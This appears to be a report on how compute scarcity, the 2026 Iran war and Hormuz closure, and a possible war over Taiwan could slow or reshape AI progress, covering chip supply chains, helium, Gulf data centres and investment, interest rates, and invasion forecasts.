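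METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some firmer evidence from a pilot experiment. METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A laboratory would want this kind of work most if chips were scarce, but the pilot tested only one task, with an easily measured goal.

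AI is much weaker at deciding what to work on. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A laboratory with plenty of compute can try many ideas and keep the few that work. After a cut, it would have to pick promising ideas before trying them, so human judgement would matter more.

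### The acceleration in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast.

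Small differences in loss can matter a lot. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects more abilities to emerge at around 0.68–0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five or six months at the new pace and more than three years at the old one.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI-driven research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. If that is right, the jump depended heavily on chips and can't easily happen again, so it is poor evidence that a laboratory could do without new chips.

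Loss also fails to capture much of AI progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4, almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress came mainly from later stages of training. The most important of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its score. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Developers can multiply the compute they use for reinforcement learning many times over while its share is small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. There was no sign of this slowdown by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. If the slowdown comes, progress will depend more on new chips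 than it does now.

Automating AI research could counteract the slowdown. OpenAI thinks AI might bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, and says AI already contributes meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Such advances would get more out of each chip, and might come even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Would scarcity make AI more efficient?

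The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued in a New York Times opinion piece that a shortage of money would improve AI, because people invent ways to save whatever is scarce. For example, after the Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many farm workers away, landlords in the flooded counties bought tractors faster than landlords in neighbouring counties. In AI, he says the collapse of expert systems pushed researchers towards methods that learn from examples. He also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built competitive models with far less compute than its Western rivals while American export controls limited its access to chips. Telecomlive's *A bursting bubble would be great for AI* excerpts Frey's piece, and Low (2025) quotes it at length in *Why A Bursting Bubble Would Make AI More Effective, Productive*.

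The landlords, however, bought machines that somebody else had already invented. AI developers who ran short of chips would have to discover their own substitutes, and they would need chips to do so. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments. The low training cost that DeepSeek published for its V3 model in December 2024 left out the company's earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek could also learn from methods that richer laboratories had already tried. If every laboratory were short of compute, each would have fewer such methods to learn from.

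As Frey argues, the expert-systems slump made hand-written rules less dominant in AI, but neural networks didn't have enough compute and data until about two decades later.

The NanoGPT speedrun might be the best evidence for his view, though he didn't mention it. In this public contest, volunteers compete to train the same small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement with no extra chips, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. At that rate, the roughly 350 steps needed for the whole improvement would cost less than $1 million. But each experiment lasts only minutes, so volunteers can try many ideas, and they spent most of their time on ones that failed. Researchers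 who want to know whether a method works in the largest models can't run such short, inexpensive tests.

Scarcity would also have to speed up algorithmic progress a great deal to make up for the lost compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithms would have to become seven times as efficient each year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate, even though experimental compute would be growing only half as fast. A cut would surely make developers less wasteful, but they can eliminate the same waste only once, while compute growth would stay slower for as long as the cut lasted.

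Frey also expected, wrongly, that scaling up the existing approach would not take AI beyond its limited results of 2025. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs came when it upgraded to a model with better pretraining.

### Forecasts of delay

Before Whitfill and colleagues built their model, forecasts of how much a shock would delay AI were mostly personal judgements. In 2024 Benjamin Todd guessed that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his timeline for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Part of his reasoning was that start-ups would struggle to raise money. A crash would also suggest that investors had become less hopeful about AI's near future, so the delay he guessed reflects more than the loss of funding.

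Since then, the growth of debt has made Todd less confident that investment would survive a crash, but AI companies also earn far more from customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. With that income, developers can pay for more of their own compute if investors leave, unless a recession drives away their customers too.

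In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed the steps to AI that could do nearly all human work cheaply, and gave each a probability. They put the chance that war would derail progress at 30%, with an invasion of Taiwan as their example, and the chance that a severe depression would do so at 5%. Neither has happened so far. The gap fits the history reasonably well, since large companies kept up their research through the Great Depression, while a war can cut off supplies that money can't replace.

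But these figures cover 20 years, and the risk is much lower if the milestone is closer. Spread evenly over that period, a 30% risk of war comes to about 5% over any three years, and a 5% risk of depression to less than 1%. The overall forecast now looks far too pessimistic, which is a reason for some caution about the individual probabilities. "Derailment" here means missing the 2043 deadline, so a crash that delayed the milestone from 2030 to 2034 would not count.

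Several AI forecasters have recently moved their predicted dates much earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even most people who worry about extreme outcomes think they are more likely to be a few years away. Sceptics complain that Anthropic withheld too much of the evidence behind the recent alarm.

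How much a crash would delay AI milestones depends heavily on how far away they are. If a fall in investment takes two years to reduce compute growth, it wouldn't delay a milestone expected in 2027, because developers would reach it with chips they had already ordered, unless lenders stopped them from finishing the data centres for those chips. If the important milestones are ten years away, nearly all of the remaining progress would come after the cut, and a lasting slowdown in compute growth could delay them by years.

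## The 2026 war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The closure cut off fuel and helium that Asian chipmakers relied on, and Iranian attacks damaged data centres in the Gulf states. More than nine months later, there is no clear sign that the war has slowed AI progress. It may have done more harm indirectly, by raising inflation and American interest rates, but that effect is hard to separate from others.

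### Nine months of disruption

The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but it did not reopen the strait. At the end of April, *Dual Hormuz Blockade Cuts Ship Transits to Near Zero* (Prem and Lee, 2026) reported that almost the only ships crossing were a few with links to Iran. A second agreement in mid-June allowed more ships through for a few weeks, and 59 ships carrying oil, gas and other commodities crossed on 24 June. After new attacks on tankers and new American strikes, only 14 crossed on 8 July, according to *Hormuz traffic nearly halts as renewed US-Iran strikes rattle energy shipping* (Avcioglu, 2026).

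Ship counts exaggerate the loss of oil because many crews switch off their tracking signals. In October, tracking services could see only about a tenth of normal traffic. But at the end of September, about 13.1 million barrels of oil a day were getting through, roughly three quarters of the usual 17.1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Remains Severely Restricted as Tanker Attacks Continue*. The flow then fell again. In late November the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day through, compared with average traffic of 138 ships a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026).

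Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published two days after the April ceasefire, considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. Apart from the brief recovery in June, that is roughly what happened, so the war has been a fair test of its forecasts. These were its ratings:

| Part of the AI industry | Main threat | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
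|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks, fear of future wars | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas income, caution | High | Medium to high |

### Why high profits protect chip production

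Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's fabs (chip factories) in Taiwan, and two of the three main makers of the memory these chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Taiwan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. By April, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%. American prices had hardly moved, because the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid for more.

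TSMC uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, but Epoch AI estimated that this cost it only about $3 billion in 2024, or under 3% of its revenue. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000. At its usual profit margin, it pays about $10,000 of that to its suppliers, mainly TSMC, which spends about $5,000 on making the chip. If electricity costs 3% of TSMC's revenue, making the chip uses about $300 of electricity. A 70% rise in the price of electricity would add $210, and a tenfold rise would add $2,700. TSMC would still make a profit in both cases without raising its own price. If it did raise its price, Nvidia could pay the increase from the $30,000 it has left after paying its suppliers.

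Gas was unlikely to become expensive enough to slow AI progress. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure of the strait could push European gas prices to almost four times their pre-war level. That is below their 2022 peak, which followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Epoch AI knew of no widespread closure of Europe's most profitable factories at that time.

Profits protect a company from high prices but not from shortages. Taiwan has to import its gas by sea, and a severe shortage might have forced it to ration electricity. Epoch AI expected the government to cut off other businesses first. Taiwan also said a major gas-producing country had promised to meet its needs.

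Existing data centres have similar protection. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for more than $15,000. Planned data centres are more vulnerable because their owners can still cancel them. Epoch AI thought a 10–20% increase in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, though developers might eventually build them in the United States instead. This forecast is hard to check because companies seldom explain why they drop projects, and borrowing also became more expensive during the year.

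The forecast for chip factories seems to have been right. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, who had not heard of any chip company shutting a plant. Production figures would be better evidence. The speed-up in AI progress during 2026 is only indirect evidence, because chips lost in the spring might not have affected new AI systems until many months later.

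### Helium

Helium was a harder test than electricity. Chipmakers use it to carry heat away from silicon wafers, and the nearest substitutes are too expensive to be practical. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist interviewed by Marketplace. The Gulf, mainly Qatar, supplied about a third of the world's helium. Taiwan was especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) showed that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

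Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers of helium. By one estimate, chipmakers consume 24% of the world's helium, so losing a third of the supply still leaves nearly three times as much as they need. A shortage should therefore fall mostly on buyers who can't pay as much, such as university laboratories.

The war damaged helium production as well as closing the shipping route. In March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the complex that produces Qatar's helium, and the Qataris said it would take at least three years to restore it fully. The price of helium for immediate delivery tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. On 10 July, China temporarily banned its own helium exports, Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*.

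Asian buyers turned to the United States, whose helium exports have risen 70% since the war began. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). South Korea had said in the spring that its reserves would last through June. Its chipmakers apparently kept working after that, so they must have found new supplies or used less than expected.

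SK Hynix said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" the helium shortage would affect it, though any supplier would want to reassure its customers. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, disclosed that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. This fits Epoch AI's view that the makers of AI chips would be among the last to run short.

They are not safe indefinitely, because some helium suppliers are drawing on underground reserves and the United States may not be able to keep exporting so much. The consultant Phil Kornbluth thinks the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait reopened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). His view is hard to reconcile with Qatar's three-year estimate, unless the helium equipment at Ras Laffan escaped the worst of the damage.

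### Data centres in the Gulf

Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, and Amazon had still not fully restored its services in the region by September. These were ordinary cloud facilities, not ones built for AI. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre under construction for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site. Stargate UAE is designed to use 1 gigawatt of power and is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus.

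Epoch AI thought fear of future attacks would do more than actual damage to delay or cancel Gulf projects. So far the UAE has changed its plans without abandoning them. People familiar with its data center project told Reuters that the later phases would probably be spread across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going as planned.

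An executive at a state-owned AI company said construction of Stargate UAE had never stopped, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that they were due to start operating before the end of the year.

But 200 megawatts is only 4% of the planned campus, and construction had begun before the war. The later phases will be a better test of whether the war has deterred developers from building in the Gulf. Reuters could not establish how much the new design would add to the cost or the schedule.

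Losing the whole campus would hurt OpenAI more than it would hurt AI progress. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, partly because electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Developers could build elsewhere, though good sites with a power connection are scarce.

### Money from the Gulf

Epoch AI was most worried about investment. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion and depend on oil and gas for new money. Gulf investments in AI had reportedly reached $300 billion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written in a leaked memo that $100 billion or more was available in the region.

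The war has probably reduced these countries' oil income by less than it reduced shipping, because it also raised the price of oil. A country that exports three quarters as much oil earns the same as before if the price rises by a third. Oil traded above $100 a barrel in the autumn, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of their oil through pipelines that avoid the strait. Qatar, which depends mainly on gas, has not benefited in these ways.

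Gulf investment in AI had not stopped by November. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with investment institutions in Abu Dhabi and that Gulf funds were discussing whether to join a funding round of $20–30 billion. However, the funds might have offered more in peacetime. Without a total for Gulf investment in AI since April, we can't tell whether Epoch AI was right about this risk.

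Even a complete stop in Gulf investment would have had a limited effect on the AI industry. Epoch AI put that investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide capital spending on AI may soon pass $1 trillion. If the Gulf's share were $50 billion, it would be 5% of $1 trillion. The loss would have fallen mainly on developers that rely on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

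### From oil prices to interest rates

Expensive oil raises the price of transport and many goods. If inflation rises enough, central banks may raise interest rates, and companies then pay more to borrow for data centres.

There is good evidence that the war raised inflation. Annual US consumer price inflation rose from 2.4% in January, before the war, to 4.2% in May, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), using a different price index, put inflation at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter. It attributed 2.3 percentage points of that to higher energy prices, in a letter quoted in Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026).

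On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 3.75–4%. It was the first increase in more than three years, and the bank had not raised the rate again by early December. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, cited the war as one reason for the increase. Petrol accounted for more than a third of the rise in prices between July and August, according to WYSO's *The Fed raises interest rates for the first time in over three years* (2026).

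But inflation would have been high even without the war. Subtracting the CBO's 2.3 points from 5.3% leaves 3%, still well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Warsh complained of 65 months of high inflation, nearly 60 of which came before the first strikes on Iran. The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates, sees more tightening* also blamed President Trump's tariffs and the AI boom's capital spending. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) partly attributed inflation to "supply shocks" in areas including energy. It dropped those words when it raised rates in September, because some officials thought price increases had become too widespread.

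A central bank can often ignore a jump in oil prices, since it can't produce more oil and the effect on inflation fades once prices stop rising. It has more reason to act if the increase spreads to other goods. The CBO expected inflation excluding food and energy to be 0.3 percentage points higher in early 2027 than it had forecast before the war. In April, the Dallas Fed had estimated that a three-month closure would add 0.2 points in 2026. These increases are small, but they could matter when inflation is already too high.

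The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, estimated in June that the war had raised interest rates by about half a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan for a data centre, that would add $50 million a year in interest. The estimate came before the Federal Reserve raised rates in September, so it reflects only what lenders were charging.

The war very probably contributed to the September increase, but it is unclear whether the Federal Reserve would have raised rates without it. Some of its officials also worried that spending on AI was pushing up prices, according to Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026). AI companies may therefore have helped cause the higher rates they now pay. Warsh expected those rates to have a greater effect in slowing data-centre construction as technology companies borrowed more,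 according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Reserve Keeps Rates Unchanged Despite Elevated Inflation* (2026).

### Military spending and weapons

The Second World War redirected much of American industry, but the war in Iran has been far too small to do that. By 1 August it had cost the Department of Defense about $38 billion, less than a twentieth of what the four largest cloud companies and Oracle were expected to invest in 2026. It is therefore a test of how interrupted supplies affect AI progress, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if a government took over chips and researchers for military work.

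The war has also used up munitions that the United States may need five years or longer to replace. The CBO warned that the shortage would be especially serious in a war against a country with many missiles, such as a conflict with China over Taiwan, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran War Has Cost US $38 Billion Over Five Months, CBO Says*.

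## A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would probably slow AI progress more than a recession or market crash, because it could cause both and would also cut off the supply of AI chips. Developers could not replace most of those chips for years at any price. By contrast, the war in Iran threatened supplies of gas and helium, which chipmakers could buy elsewhere at a higher price. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people, and has not ruled out taking it by force. American officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely.

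### From a design to an AI chip

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how companies in several countries produce an Nvidia chip:

1. Design. Nvidia plans the circuits in the United States, using specialised software.
2. Fabrication. TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers and cuts them into processors.
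3. Memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed data to the processor very quickly.
4. Advanced packaging. TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a layer that connects them. Its method is called CoWoS.
5. Assembly. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, build the finished chips into servers, often in factories abroad.

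Fabrication and packaging happen mostly in Taiwan, and many smaller parts come from there too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production range from about 60% to more than 90%, mainly because people define "advanced" differently. Bloomberg (2026) estimates that in 2024 Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (those that process data rather than store it). Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* gives 68% for 2023, but includes 16-nanometre technology, which is about ten years old (smaller numbers mean newer technology). Mint's *'No more wafers'* reports that by December 2026 TSMC was making more than 90% of leading-edge chips, and that nearly all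 of its 2-nanometre chips came from Taiwan. The higher figures are a better guide for AI, because nobody could build a competitive AI chip with ten-year-old technology.

TSMC's share of advanced packaging is about 90%, according to *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026), but it may be falling. In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected other companies to provide 50,000–60,000 of nearly 200,000 wafers a month, which would leave TSMC with 70–75%. Taiwan's share would fall by less, because the largest independent packaging company, ASE, is also Taiwanese.

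### Factories outside Taiwan

The most important alternative is TSMC's campus in Arizona. Its first fab has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, with about the same proportion of working chips as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Nvidia has used 4-nanometre technology for many of its AI chips. TSMC aims to start making 3-nanometre chips in a second fab in the third quarter of 2027 and 2-nanometre chips in a third by the end of the decade, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

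TSMC started work on a fifth fab in Arizona on 4 December 2026. It plans to spend $265 billion there on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). About 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips should be in Arizona once the announced fabs are complete.

For now, TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even a processor made in Arizona has to go to Taiwan before it becomes a finished AI chip. If China blockaded the island tomorrow, the Arizona fab could keep producing processors, but another company would have to package them. Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, is the obvious candidate, but it would need time to adapt the designs and expand its capacity.

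Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips. Focus Taiwan reported that Samsung took 5.9% of the revenue from making chips for other companies in the second quarter of 2026, against TSMC's 72.5%. Samsung makes most of its chips in South Korea, but in 2025 it agreed to make AI chips for Tesla at a new factory in Texas. Intel began making chips with its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025, mainly for its own products. Both companies could take some of TSMC's customers after a war, but both have far less capacity than TSMC.

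### Blockade, invasion and destruction

The AI chips already in data centres would survive a war over Taiwan, because very few of them are on the island. But the installed stock of compute would almost stop growing. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold annual growth, which turns a stock of 100 units into 260 in a year. Suppose a war then cut the supply of new chips by 90%, from 160 units a year to 16, and 5% of existing chips failed permanently each year. Owners would add 16 units and lose 13, so the stock would grow by about 1%. Both percentages are guesses, but any large cut in supply would slow compute growth far more than flat spending on chips would.

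A short blockade would do the least damage. Bloomberg expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks and says idle fabs might need months to restart. Data-centre owners could make repairs for a while with spares and parts from broken servers. At a 5% annual failure rate, they would lose only about 1% of their chips in three months. A blockade of that length might therefore delay AI progress by several months. Bloomberg's model assumes a year-long blockade, but its economists think a real one would end much sooner.

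China might also use a blockade to get control of TSMC. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, China starts military "exercises" around the island, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Beijing offers to buy 51% of the company and protect its shipping. If Taiwan accepted, chip shipments would soon resume, but American developers would need China's permission to buy the chips.

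An invasion could stop the fabs without damaging them. Cyberattacks might cut their power, and engineers might refuse to come to work during a siege. If Taiwan held out, TSMC could probably restart within months of the fighting ending. If China won, the fabs might stay idle for much longer. They rely on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and tens of thousands of specialised engineers, many of whom would leave, according to *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*. The United States might also ban sales to a Chinese-controlled TSMC, as it already bans sales of the best chipmaking machines to China, and even undamaged fabs would then be of little use.

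The worst case would be the destruction of the fabs. Chinese missiles could hit them by accident, because many military targets are nearby. Taiwan might also disable the fabs itself to keep them from China. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* examines whether Taiwan could destroy or sabotage them, or evacuate essential staff. Evacuation would help the rest of the world most, because the engineers could work at new fabs elsewhere. If the shortage lasted four years and 5% of chips failed each year, nearly a fifth of the chips running when the war began would be lost, and the rest would be old by the industry's standards.

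A war would also leave AI developers with fewer customers and investors. Bloomberg estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its output. Output would fall by 11% in China and by 6.6% in the United States, about a quarter of the American decline in the Great Depression. A year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world output. These figures assume that neither country attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. If every industry that depends on chips stopped production, the loss could exceed 15%.

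### How long recovery would take

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC and another that the world's production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate measures. A rival could catch up with TSMC's technology by making one equally good chip, but it would need many new fabs to make as many chips as TSMC does. The 15-year estimate is about total production. It also assumes that the world would lose Taiwan's engineers, and that Samsung and Intel could not run their own fabs without Taiwanese materials, which other countries would need years to replace. It dates from 2022, before TSMC had produced anything in Arizona.

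TSMC's record in Arizona suggests how quickly companies can build new fabs. The first took over three years, from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. The third will probably take four to five years. TSMC had help from Taiwanese engineers and suppliers, and after a war some of them would be dead, trapped or working for China. But governments would be desperate for chips and could waive permits and pay for round-the-clock construction. Four or five years therefore seems a reasonable guess for replacing a large part of the lost production, and 20 months looks far too short.

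AI developers could recover sooner than other buyers, because they could pay more for the remaining capacity. Apple expected to receive more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. A large AI chip contains roughly 16 times as much silicon as a phone chip, so the same wafers could hold about 6 million AI chips, though fewer would work because larger chips are more likely to have defects. This very rough calculation suggests that packaging and memory could limit the supply of AI chips more than fabrication would. Packaging plants are generally quicker to build than fabs. Memory would be harder to replace, because most of it comes from South Korea, whose economic output Bloomberg expects to fall by 23% in a war.

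### Could a war speed AI up?

A war would give governments a strong reason to spend on AI, as the Second World War did with radar. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Domino Theory. Together these come to at most about 0.1% of what the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. But while chips were scarce, extra spending would mostly raise their price.

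The government could do more by making developers pool their compute. If four developers had equal amounts, a single project could use four times as much as any of them had alone, without any new chips. If each developer's compute is growing fourfold a year, that is equivalent to skipping ahead one year. But the government could do this only once, and the developers would have to give up most of their separate experiments.

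*Taiwan war timelines* raises the possibility that American or Chinese leaders would realise during the war how important advanced AI is and start secret efforts like the Manhattan Project. But each side would then have a reason to attack the other's fabs and data centres, which could greatly delay AI. A war seems most likely to speed up AI if it is a short blockade that frightens governments into spending more and leaves the fabs intact.

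### Who would have more compute?

American developers start with a large lead. Domino Theory cites a prediction that xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft would each have at least a million AI chips in 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced about 200,000 in 2025. At that rate it would need at least five years to match one of the four American companies, and its chips are not as good. China also gets some of its compute from TSMC and Nvidia, and would lose access to both in a war.

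China would have an advantage because it could keep making its own chips. In Bloomberg's model, a war cuts Chinese manufacturers' chip supply by 30% and production of advanced electronics in the rest of the world by 75%. China might rely even less on Taiwan in future. Its regulators have considered stopping companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

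Whether China would overtake the United States therefore depends mainly on how long the shortage lasts. After a few months, America's larger stock of chips would matter most, but after five years many of those chips would have failed or become obsolete, and each country's new production would matter more. *Taiwan war timelines* describes the outcome as very uncertain but suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead, helped by Intel and TSMC's fabs in Arizona. It also warns that America might give China better access to chips as part of a peace deal.

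Analysts also disagree because they count different chips. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* describes a scenario in which Taiwan and South Korea drop out of chipmaking and China becomes the leading producer. That is plausible if all chips are counted, since China makes huge numbers of older ones for cars and appliances. It is much less certain for AI chips, which China has struggled to make in large numbers without the most advanced Dutch machines.

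### How likely is a war?

Officials have recently become less worried about 2027, the year by which China's leader, Xi Jinping, reportedly wanted his military to be ready to invade Taiwan. In late 2025 the Pentagon said China was preparing to be able to win a war over the island by then. But on 18 March 2026 American intelligence agencies said China did not currently plan to invade in 2027 (Reuters, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). They added that Chinese officials saw "a high risk of failure" in a landing (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). Some China specialists called the assessment faulty (The Washington Times, 2026).

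At the start of October, current and former American officials still thought China was unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, according to Volný's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027*. One reason was that Xi's purges had left only two of the seven members of China's top military body in place. But OBOZ.UA's *У США оцінили, чи піде Китай на вторгнення на Тайвань* reports that they thought the risk might rise if Taiwan's ruling party won the 2028 presidential election. In September, Taiwan's defence ministry judged that China's ability to land troops was still inadequate. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *New report shows PLA prioritizing joint island-landing capabilities* expected China to complete its preparations in stages between 2030 and 2035.

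Forecasters gave higher odds than these statements might suggest. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events with play money, bettors put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to *Taiwan war timelines*, a post published before mid-June 2026. These odds imply a 15% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029. The post's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it, and the officials' later comments also make it look high. But the odds probably don't include a blockade. In February 2026, Bloomberg considered both a war and a full blockade unlikely for now, but gave no percentages.

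Even a 15% chance of war would matter to AI forecasts, but *Taiwan war timelines* argues that most forecasts ignore the risk or assume that any war would be about AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, China considers attacking Taiwan only because the United States is ahead in compute. The criticism is reasonable, at least for milestones more than a year or two away.

Forecasters could give one date for peace and another for war. Suppose somebody expects a milestone in 2032 if there is peace, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a war that would delay it by four years. The chance of war adds less than ten months to the average forecast, but the milestone would come in either 2032 or 2036.

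### Does competition over AI make war more likely?

Taiwan's importance to the chip industry was thought to protect it, because an attack would hurt China's own economy. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened this "silicon shield" by denying China the best Taiwanese chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead through AI, they might attack Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply. They would have reason to act soon, because the United States is unlikely to become independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and losing the supply would hurt it less after that.

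Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also have doubts. They expect politics to remain the most important factor in China's decision, and they point to China's weak economy and its military's lack of combat experience. It is also unclear whether Xi believes that AI will soon be powerful enough to justify a war.

The Council on Foreign Relations makes a stronger case against the idea. China wanted Taiwan long before modern AI existed, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to taking it. If he wanted TSMC's fabs, it would make little sense for his regulators to stop Chinese companies from using them. This is good evidence that China is not planning a war to capture the fabs, but much weaker evidence against a war to deny them to the United States, because the less China depends on TSMC, the less it would lose if the fabs were destroyed.

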